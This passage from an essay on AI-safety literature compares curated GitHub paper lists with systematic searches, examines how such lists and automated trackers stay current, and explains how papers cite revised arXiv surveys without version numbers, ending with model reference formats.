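Each list contained about 10 percent of the surveys found by the search. Together they had 113 of the 984, or 11 percent.

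The comparison is a little unfair to the lists because their curators last updated them in February and May 2025, while the search ran until August. But age explains only part of the gap. Of the 984 surveys, 550 date from 2024 or earlier. Even if all 113 shared surveys came from those years, the lists would have covered only 21 percent of those 550. The rest of the gap must come from which surveys the curators knew about or chose to include. For example, the search found more than 80 surveys on health, which a curator interested in how language models work might not want.

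The search had gaps too, missing 72 of the 185 surveys on the two lists, or 39 percent. Some may have unusual titles, as *On the Essence and Prospect* does, and others may not have met the criteria of Hort and colleagues. A curator who reads widely can recognise a survey whatever its title, so using both methods gives a more complete collection than using either alone.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of surveys. If the lists and the search found surveys independently, the search should have found the same share of unlisted surveys as of listed ones (113 of 185, or 61 percent). The search found 984 surveys, so the total would be 984 divided by 0.61, or about 1,600. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. The true number of surveys is probably higher, because a well-known survey is more likely to turn up in both the lists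 and the search.

Another comparison gave the opposite result. Chu and colleagues found their 31 safety benchmarks by searching Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, then looked for them in four curated GitHub lists. The lists included all 31 and no others that qualified.

This was an easier test for several reasons. It pooled four lists that the researchers had picked for being actively maintained. The benchmarks covered only jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements by a model) and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). New benchmarks also tend to attract attention because other researchers need them for their experiments. So the lists can be complete for prominent papers on popular topics and still omit most of a wider literature. This makes them useful for finding the standard jailbreak tests, but not for checking that nobody has tried an obscure idea.

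Researchers also use the lists to choose which papers to study, which makes gaps in the lists more serious. Chu and colleagues needed ordinary safety papers to compare with the benchmarks. A search for papers on hallucination returned about 37,100 results, most of them irrelevant, so they took 382 papers from the four lists instead. They acknowledge that their findings therefore apply to the more visible part of safety research.

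### Eight lists compared

The table below combines the quick measures for eight lists. Each figure was correct on the date given, but the list may have changed since. A dash means no date or number is on record. The seventh row is a companion list on harmful fine-tuning, in which further training removes a model's safeguards. The GitHub account git-disl maintains this list, and its figures come from Context Awesome's *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers* page.

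| List | Created | Last recorded change | Newest entry | Stars | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ydyjya | October 2023 | About August 2025 | December 2023 in topic tables (January 2025 copy) | About 1,900 (June 2026) | One person |
| CryptoAILab | January 2024 | New account name, by January 2026 | – | 1,866 (February 2026) | Five organisers |
| JShollaj | 2023 | – | – | 1,123 (October 2024) | One person |
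| PKU-Alignment | 1 November 2023 | 2 November 2023 (May 2025 record) | No papers listed | 133 (May 2025) | Survey authors |
| Magnetic2014 | About late 2023 | Same as creation (September 2025 copy) | 2023 | – | Survey authors |
| xingjunm | Early 2025 | March or April 2026 | 2025 or later | 256 (April 2026) | Survey author |
| git-disl | By September 2024 | December 2025 or later | December 2025 or later | 245 (June 2026) | Survey authors |
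| Röttger | January 2024 | 4 April 2025 (November 2025 copy) | February 2025 | Not on GitHub | One researcher |

The two lists with the most recent confirmed entries, by xingjunm and git-disl, have about 250 stars each. The most popular list has more than seven times as many, but its front page is much older. Eight lists are too few to show a general pattern, but sorting these by stars would not put the most current ones first.

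The quick measures can also conflict for a single list. In April 2026, SourcePulse rated xingjunm's list "Inactive" for responsiveness, although the last commit was three weeks old. The owner was evidently still updating the repository but responding to other people slowly or not at all. The commit date matters more to someone who only reads the list, while the rating matters more to an author who wants a paper added.

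A list's front page may not show how current the list is. The newest item in CryptoAILab's news section, for example, is a January 2025 message celebrating the list's first birthday. The front page gives only the current totals, so a reader would have to compare dated copies or look through the commits to find out how many papers, if any, the organisers have added since.

### Whether the survey or its list lasts longer

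Since a companion list is easier to update than its survey, it should stay current for longer, but in practice this varies.

*AI Alignment* was last revised about 17 months after the last recorded push to its repository, PKU-Alignment's *AlignmentSurvey* (2023). But the team never meant the repository to be a running list. The README describes it as "not the main focus" and directs visitors to the survey and alignmentsurvey.com, and this text is unchanged in a February 2026 copy of the repository. The repository's stated purpose was to give readers a place for discussion, and it had no open issues in May 2025.

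The team's promise of continual updates therefore rests on the website. Moving a collection from GitHub to a website can improve its presentation, but it makes it harder to tell whether anyone still maintains the collection. GitHub shows when a repository last changed, while an ordinary website has no public record of edits. Readers can instead look for the newest paper on each page or compare dated copies in a web archive.

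*Safety at Scale* and its list seem to have stopped growing at about the same time. The survey's August 2025 revision was the last one planned, and nothing in the README commits the team to continuing the list separately. xingjunm's README gives a total of 390 technical papers, while the survey's arXiv page gives 706. The list includes papers from mid-2025 conferences, so the team has probably added entries without updating the total. A coverage test based on the stated total would underestimate the list.

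Other lists cover more recent papers than their surveys do. Hort and colleagues discuss only the 424 surveys from their first search. They put the 560 from the second in a GitHub repository because there were too many to work into the text. The article's coverage ends in September 2024 and the repository's in August 2025. For the 11 months in between, readers get the names of surveys but no account of how they differ.

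The list on harmful fine-tuning also kept growing. Its survey was accepted by *ACM Computing Surveys*, and the list had 179 entries by June 2026, including a paper from December 2025. A link to the list in ydyjya is dated September 2024, so the maintainers kept updating it for at least 15 months. The narrow topic probably helps, because one group can read nearly everything on a single kind of attack but couldn't do so for safety as a whole.

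Röttger and colleagues opened SafetyPrompts.com in January 2024, before their survey, and used it to find datasets for the review. The site began as an unfinished list of 44 datasets they already knew. They advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more, over a third of the 144 datasets eventually reviewed. The team then searched the references of the papers behind these 95 datasets, did the same for each new find, and added another 49.

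The review by Röttger and colleagues covers datasets published before 17 December 2024, and they said they would add later ones to the website. By 4 April 2025 the catalogue had grown to 149 datasets. A copy of the site from November 2025 still shows the April date and the same total. Of the reviewed datasets, 59 came out in 2024, nearly five a month. At that rate, about 34 more would have appeared in the seven months after April, and Röttger and colleagues expected 2025 to be busier than 2024. Unless the copy was out of date, the catalogue was quickly falling behind new publications.

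Publication may have reduced the incentive to update, as it can for surveys, because new entries could no longer improve the review. This would also explain lists like Magnetic2014's, which the team uploaded to accompany a finished survey and then didn't update. It doesn't explain the harmful fine-tuning list, whose maintainers may need it for their ongoing research.

Either the survey or its GitHub list may be more current, so a reader has to check both. Even when the list is ahead, the difference may be small. For example, the SafetyPrompts catalogue was less than four months ahead of its review when the updates apparently stopped.

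### Rules against neglect

Volunteers on Sindre Sorhus's index of "awesome" lists have debated how to identify neglected ones. In the GitHub thread *No longer actively maintained repositories*, the user chaconnewu posted the lists that had received no push in the previous three months. Others objected that this was weak evidence of neglect, because some lists have a small community or an obscure topic and some are finished.

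Several participants thought it mattered more whether the owner was reviewing pull requests. An inactive owner may have no proposals to review, but one who leaves dozens unanswered is turning away help. But one participant pointed out that owners could review a few requests just to satisfy the rule. Reviewing new links also does nothing about old ones that have become obsolete. Another participant mentioned a list that looked abandoned on GitHub because its owner had moved it to GitLab.

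JesseTG suggested asking maintainers to check in about every six months if they had no other reason to update. A finished list could then stay in the index as long as its owner answered. But someone would have to send the reminders and record the replies, and a reply would show only that the owner was still reachable. Another participant proposed using automatic measures only to suggest which lists deserve a closer look. This seems the most sensible use of them, since a program can detect a lack of recent pushes but not whether a list is complete.

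Any such rule has limited effect. The index can remove its link to a neglected list, but the list stays on GitHub with its stars, and people will keep finding it through search engines. Most of the safety lists are probably not in the index at all.

Adding maintainers protects a list against one person losing interest, but only if the owner agrees. In the GitHub discussion, one contributor described a list of resources on the query language GraphQL that had 79 open pull requests and almost two months without activity. The contributor emailed the owner in January 2020 and got no reply. The backlog later reached 112, and volunteers still couldn't merge anything because the owner hadn't given them access. The volunteers could have copied the list to another account, but the stars and incoming links would have stayed with the original.

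Owners can avoid this by appointing a second maintainer while they are still active. Survey teams are well placed to do so because they already have several people who know the subject. The catalogue at SafetyPrompts.com names one maintainer, who was on a postdoctoral contract. These contracts are usually short, and the maintainer's next job may leave less time for the catalogue.

Handing a list to a new maintainer can keep it current. A participant in the discussion reported taking over a neglected list on web components and updating it. But a change of owner or address can confuse readers. After CryptoAILab's list moved from one account to another, the ecosyste.ms database had entries for it under both names, and readers could easily mistake the old entry for a separate, abandoned list.

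When nobody wants to maintain a list any longer, its owner can archive the repository. GitHub then displays a notice and makes the contents read-only, so readers know not to expect new papers. This would suit a list like Magnetic2014's, which is still a reasonable guide to alignment research up to 2023. But archiving also stops people from reporting broken links, and owners who have lost interest in a list seldom return to archive it.

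Dated editions avoid much of the problem because readers know what period each one covers, which most continuously updated lists don't make clear. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, for example, has its year in the title. Its compilers also publish a spreadsheet of papers and research agendas and put their data on GitHub, so another team could reuse both for a later edition. Readers do have to wait for each edition.

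### Automated trackers

A program can search for new papers every day, even if the list's maintainer loses interest. The Guardrail, a website by an independent developer, collects new papers from arXiv daily and uses the language model Gemini 3 Flash to filter and tag them. It also covers the 2025 papers from the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Each week the model ranks the ten best papers by significance and novelty, and readers can receive them by email.

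This solves the delay, because a paper can appear on The Guardrail soon after arXiv announces it, even if its author has never heard of the site. The developer thinks the model catches most relevant papers but gives no measured rate, so the site's coverage needs testing as much as any handmade list's does.

A tracker also needs to be tested for irrelevant papers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program reads 10,000 papers a month, of which 500 are about safety. If it keeps 95 percent of the safety papers and wrongly keeps 2 percent of the others, it will list 475 relevant papers and 190 irrelevant ones. More than a quarter of the list would be irrelevant, even though the error rates sound low. A stricter filter would remove some of the irrelevant papers but also lose more of the safety papers, probably including those with unusual vocabulary.

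Trackers also miss whatever their sources leave out. In the list by Magnetic2014, 13 of the 16 entries on inner alignment are blog posts, mostly from the forum LessWrong. A program that reads only arXiv and conference papers would have missed all 13. The *Shallow review* includes blog posts for this reason, though it acknowledges that it mostly captures work that is easy to write up as a paper. A tracker could add forums to its sources, but the model would then have to separate research from ordinary discussion.

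For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another developer used a language model to build a database of existing papers, with a condensed record of each. The records are short enough for an AI system working on a specific problem to read them all and choose which papers to examine in full. This helps people who know what they are looking for, and it may suit a large literature better than any fixed set of categories. But the database will go out of date, as a list does, unless the developer keeps running the program on new papers.

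Readers who rely on a tracker lose a person's judgement that a paper is worth their time. How much they lose depends on the list it replaces. Many curators add any paper that fits the topic, often at the author's request, and a language model can probably sort papers by topic about as well. A short list by someone who has worked in the field for years is harder to replace. That person may know that a result failed to replicate or that an unfashionable paper influenced much of the later work, which a new paper's abstract wouldn't mention.

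The most practical arrangement is probably the one Lin and colleagues propose for live surveys, in which a program finds papers and people judge them. A curator could then publish both the program's full output and a short selection, but someone would have to pay for the model and notice when a source changed its format. The Guardrail started with a small grant, and its developer has promised to keep maintaining it. Its code is public, so someone else could take over if the developer stopped.

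## How papers cite a survey or list that keeps changing

*Scopes of Alignment* (January 2025) cites *AI Alignment* with the year 2023 and an arXiv identifier that has no version number. The identifier then led to v5, from May 2024. In December 2026 it leads to v6, from April 2025, which is newer than the citing paper. Only the citing authors know which of the first five versions they read. The year suggests v1 or v2, the only versions from 2023, but many authors give the year of the first version whichever one they used.

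### How a reference without a version can mislead

A claim may disappear after someone cites it. In 2023, the abstract of *AI Alignment* mentioned that hundreds of AI experts and public figures had expressed concern about AI risks, and quoted their call to make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The current abstract contains neither statement. Readers who follow a citation of the 2023 abstract now find a version without these statements, and could easily conclude that the citing paper is wrong.

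A citation can mislead readers when a survey later adds material. *AI Alignment*, for example, added its section on weak-to-strong generalization after v2. A reader who follows a "2023" reference and finds that section might credit the survey with discussing the idea before OpenAI did, or wonder why the citing paper ignored a topic that its source covers.

A reference can also mislead readers about the age of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI risks for policymakers, dates *AI Alignment* to 2023. An official who sees only the reference list would think the survey was three years old, although v6 was only ten months old when the report came out. The reference doesn't show which version the report used. If it used the 2023 text, the date is right but the link leads to a different text.

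### arXiv's remedy

The problem of citing a text that later changes is older than arXiv. *Library & Information Services*, a 1998 wish list for astronomy libraries, traces the "version problem" back to preprints on paper. Researchers who quoted a preprint would most likely never notice what had changed in the published article.

In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), Paul Ginsparg writes that arXiv numbers the versions of a paper to prevent both the backdating of new claims and "dangling citations" to content later removed from the paper.

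Version numbers prevent confusion about which version was cited only if the citation includes them, which arXiv recommends but doesn't require. Ginsparg's example identifier has no version number, and he describes this as how people have cited arXiv papers for decades.

For most papers, leaving the version number out of a citation does no harm. Lin, Yu and colleagues found that 60.5 percent of the published computer science preprints in their sample, and 73 percent of the unpublished ones, had only one version. A survey with six versions is unusual, but researchers tend to cite it without a version number too.

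Authors take more care when citing ordinary web pages than arXiv papers. The reference list in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives access dates for many blog posts and company pages, but only plain links for most arXiv papers. For one preprint, it also gives the version number (v3) and the date of the last revision. These details take up less than a line and let a reader open the exact version cited.

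### Fourteen reference lists

The table below shows how 14 papers from 2025 and 2026 cite *AI Alignment* or *Safety at Scale*.

| | *AI Alignment* | *Safety at Scale* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Cite the arXiv text | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cite the journal text | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Give only authors, title and year | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Give a version number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the ten references to an arXiv text has a version number. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't establish how common the omission is. Even if the sample were random, up to about 28 percent of all such references could have version numbers, according to Wilson's formula.

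At least four of the eight references to the arXiv text of *AI Alignment* give the year as 2023. These are in *Scopes of Alignment*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) give 2024. None of these six references gives the year of the newest version available when the citing paper first appeared. The other two references are in *Stream Aligner* (2025) and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

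The reference in *Misalignment or misuse?* is the most useful of the eight because it gives a full date, 1 May 2024, which readers can match to v5 in the submission history. The paper probably used v5 when it was no longer the latest version, since v6 had come out two months before the paper did.

Author names can also be a clue to which version a paper cites. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, from November 2026, dates the survey to 2023, the year of its first version, but lists Lukas Vierling and Donghai Hong among its first ten authors. Neither was on the author list in 2023, so the reference doesn't match any version of the survey. Older references omit both names.

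Two papers, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) and *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), cite the journal text of *AI Alignment*. In the journal version, "A Comprehensive Survey" in the title became "A Contemporary Survey", and the author list grew from 24 names to 29. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* also dates from November 2026, so in that month one paper cited "A Comprehensive Survey" from 2023 and another cited "A Contemporary Survey" from 2025. A reader of both reference lists could easily mistake them for separate works.

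The title of *Safety at Scale* has also changed. *SafeVid* (2025) and Wang and colleagues cite it under a title ending in "Large Model Safety"; the ending later became "Large Model and Agent Safety". Both citing papers first appeared in April or May 2025, when v3 was the newest version. The new title therefore probably dates from v4 or later, and a reference that uses it is probably to one of those versions.

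*JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) cites the survey by its new title and lists all 48 authors, but gives no identifier or journal, so a reader has to search for the title and then guess which text is meant. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) cites the survey as an article in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*.

The citing papers can change too. *Lingua-SafetyBench* first appeared in January 2026, but its reference list includes a preprint whose identifier begins with 2602, for February 2026, so the list must have changed after the first version. Anyone counting citations in reference lists should therefore record which version of each citing paper they used, because another version may give a different result.

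### Larger citation studies

A much larger count is possible, but the big studies of arXiv citations have had other aims. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) compared 744,583 arXiv papers with articles in Web of Science, a citation database. They found that researchers cited the arXiv versions sooner than the journal articles, but that these citations declined faster. They matched references to arXiv papers by the subject prefix and digits of the identifier, so they counted references to v1 and v5 as references to the same paper.

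An earlier study that paired preprints with journal articles did not treat two texts as the same document if the title, authors or abstract had changed significantly. This rule would cause problems for revised surveys. A similar study today might fail to match the arXiv and journal texts of *AI Alignment*, which differ in both title and author list.

*Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) used an even larger collection, extracting about 4.68 million references with arXiv identifiers from more than half a billion references in the Scopus database. It then used dates, not version numbers, to separate citations made before journal publication from those made afterwards. With little extra work, a similar program could also record whether a "v" and a number follow each identifier. This would give the share of version-specific citations, provided the database kept the references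 as the authors wrote them.

Anyone can try a rough version of this for a single paper by using Google Scholar to search within the papers that cite it for its identifier followed by "v1", "v2" and so on. For a 2012 preprint with about 609 citations, this search returned four results for v1 and six for v2, together under 2 percent of the citations, although it misses papers whose full text Google Scholar can't read. The result is weak evidence about surveys, but it is consistent with the hand count.

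### Tools that leave out the version

Most researchers copy references from a website or save them in a reference manager, and the records they get often already lack the version number.

arXiv's own pages encourage this. The "Cite as" line for *Safety at Scale* begins with the identifier alone and gives the form ending in "v6" underneath, in brackets. The DOI below that has no version either. arXiv also exports references in BibTeX, a format that many computer scientists paste straight into their papers. The exported record has no version suffix, and its year is normally that of the newest version.

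The year in a reference can be that of the first version or of the latest version when someone saved the record, and readers can't tell which convention the author followed. For example, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* dates a well-known paper on learned optimization to 2021, although the paper's identifier shows that arXiv announced it in June 2019. The reference may use the year of a later version.

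A survey's suggested citation can add to the problem. The one for *AI Alignment* gives the year 2023 and no version, so readers who follow the team's suggestion leave the version out. The team could instead suggest one citation for the survey in general and another for the current version, but someone would have to update the second after every revision.

Several references in the hand count probably came from Google Scholar. Four of them name exactly ten authors, then "et al.", and put "arXiv preprint arXiv" before the identifier, as Google Scholar's ready-made citations usually do. The reference list in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also gives one preprint a volume and issue number, "2(1)", although arXiv has neither. Someone unfamiliar with arXiv might mistake this for a version number. An automatic record that combined new author data with an old date would also explain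 the list's mismatched reference to *AI Alignment*.

Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar try to group copies of a work under one entry, which gives authors a single citation count and saves readers from sorting through duplicates. Google Scholar's "all versions" link leads to copies on different websites, not to arXiv's v1, v2 and so on. An entry may show the journal's title and date while its PDF link opens the arXiv text, or the reverse. If the title has changed, the services may list the two texts as separate works.

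Software that corrects references can also direct readers to a text that lacks the cited passage. *PreprintResolver* (2023) presents a tool that looks up the published version of an arXiv preprint in literature databases. For an ordinary research paper, citing the published version instead of the preprint is usually an improvement. For *AI Alignment*, the tool could replace the full survey with the condensed journal article, which might not contain the passage someone cited. *PreprintResolver*'s own reference list names the version of at least four preprints.

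Copies on other websites can lag behind arXiv. ar5iv, which converts arXiv papers into web pages, has a copy of the survey by Zhao and colleagues that still shows v13, from November 2023, which is 16 months older than arXiv's v16. The copy's abstract still describes the survey as an "up-to-date review", and only the version label on the title page shows that it is not. Someone who read this copy and cited the survey without a version would send readers to a different text from the one they had used.

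The AI company Hugging Face has pages for arXiv papers, and these can also be out of date. In the forum post *How to update paper metadata with the latest version* (2026), an author reported that one page still had the title from v1 about two weeks after v5 appeared with a new title and abstract. arXiv's own data feed already had the new title. A reference copied from an outdated page keeps the old title even if the page is later corrected.

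Tools can also preserve the version. An entry on the bibliography site BibBase for *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) includes "version: 1" and an access date of 14 November 2024. The layout suggests that a reference manager produced it. The version number shows that the person had saved an old text, since v3 had been available for about three months by then.

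### Citing a GitHub list

A GitHub list has no version number or DOI unless its owner creates one. Most people cite the repository's address, which always shows the current contents. This causes more trouble than an arXiv reference without a version number, because a curator can change a list several times a day, move it, or delete it.

The most precise way to identify a list's contents is by commit. GitHub gives every commit a 40-character identifier and usually displays the first seven characters. A URL that contains the identifier shows the files as they were just after that commit. A reader can get this URL in less than a minute without the curator's help. The URL stops working if the owner deletes the repository, and it may stop working if they rewrite its history.

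The curator can also attach a tag, a readable label such as "2026-12", to a commit and publish it as a release. "The December 2026 release" is much easier to understand than a string of letters and digits. A tag is less reliable than a commit identifier, though, because the owner can move it to another commit. Few curators will publish releases regularly unless they already think of the list as a series of editions.

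A web archive keeps a dated copy outside GitHub, and that copy can survive the loss of the repository. Anyone can ask the Internet Archive to save a public page, but saving a list's front page doesn't necessarily save the rest of the list. *Awesome-LLM-Safety* keeps its fuller lists in subfolders, so an archived front page would omit most of the papers. The person citing the list has to save the page they used.

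Zenodo is the best option for a permanent edition because it gives each version its own DOI and the whole series another. Under the system described on its help page *What is DOI versioning?*, a curator who deposited a list every three months for three years would have 12 version DOIs and one general DOI, which would lead to the newest deposit.

Readers can't work out one version's Zenodo DOI from another's, for example by adding ".v2", because the DOIs deliberately contain no version number. The metadata links the versions, and search services can read it. Zenodo creates a new version only when the files change, whereas arXiv also creates one for a corrected title. A new version DOI is therefore slightly better evidence of changed content than a new arXiv version number.

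None of these methods captures material kept outside the repository, such as CryptoAILab's spreadsheet or the Notion page for *llm sp*. A commit identifier specifies an exact version of either repository, but the reader may have consulted the spreadsheet or Notion page instead. Someone who used the spreadsheet should cite it, with the date, and keep a copy.

### Citing the version or the whole work

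Citing a work as a whole directs readers to the newest text, which serves those who want an introduction to alignment better than the one a researcher happened to read in 2023. It also helps them avoid errors that the authors have since corrected.

Another reason is that survey authors would gain even less credit from updating if every revision started again with no citations. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing, describes a case in which citations were split between a biology preprint, with 27 in Web of Science, and the journal article that followed, with 2,304. The 27 were listed under several different source names, so an author would have had to search for them.

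This objection is weak when applied to arXiv version numbers. The version suffix comes after the identifier, so a program can ignore it, as Larivière and colleagues' matching method did. All versions also share a DOI. The split in The Scholarly Kitchen's example was between a preprint and a journal article, which leaving out version numbers would not prevent. Citations of separate Zenodo DOIs could be harder to combine, but the metadata contains the information databases need to do it.

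When a claim depends on the wording or contents of a survey, naming the version is the safer default. Readers sent to an old version can still open the newest one from its arXiv page, but nothing there tells someone who starts from the newest version which older one the citing author used.

CERN's *DOI versioning*, a help page for a repository that uses the same two kinds of DOI as Zenodo, similarly advises authors to normally cite the specific version so that others can find exactly what they used. The general DOI is for citing an evolving work without specifying a version.

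| Purpose of the citation | What to cite |
|---|---|
| Recommending a survey or list to newcomers | The work, without a version |
| Repeating a definition, number or argument | The version read, with the section or page |
| Stating that a topic or paper is missing | The version or commit read, with its date |
| Showing when an idea first appeared in a survey | The earliest version that contains it |
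| Relying on a claim because referees approved it | The journal text |

Claims that a survey or list omits something need the most care. A paper could correctly have stated in November 2023 that *AI Alignment* had no section on weak-to-strong generalization. The next revisions made that statement look false, and it would be hard to defend without a version number. A count of the papers in a list needs the same care, because a single commit can make it wrong.

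*Submission Version Availability* suggests that authors use the Comments field to explain how their versions differ, for example by pointing readers to a longer conference version, a shortened summary and a journal version under the same identifier. If the *AI Alignment* team ever posted the condensed journal article as v7, a comment could direct readers who want the full set of references to v6.

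### Model references

A reference to a particular version of a survey needs the version number and its date. The date of the first version is also worth including, because it explains why the identifier looks older than the text. In this example, YYMM.NNNNN stands for the survey's arXiv identifier:

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, J., Qiu, T., Chen, B., et al.) first appeared on 30 October 2023, and version 6 is dated 4 April 2025. A citation to version 6 can give both dates and include the version number in the arXiv identifier, as in arXiv:YYMM.NNNNNv6.

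A citation that only recommends the survey in general can omit "v6" and both dates, and give the year as 2023. If the paper also cites the journal article, that article should have its own entry with the journal's title, author list and DOI, because the arXiv and journal texts differ too much to share one.

A reference to a list needs the owner's account name, the commit and the file. Here the Xs stand for the commit identifier:

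> ydyjya. *Awesome-LLM-Safety*. GitHub repository, README file, commit XXXXXXX, 24 January 2025. Archived copy: address and date saved.

The commit's date shows how old the list was, and readers can still consult the archived copy if the repository disappears. If the curator has deposited that version on Zenodo, its version DOI can replace both the commit and the archived copy.
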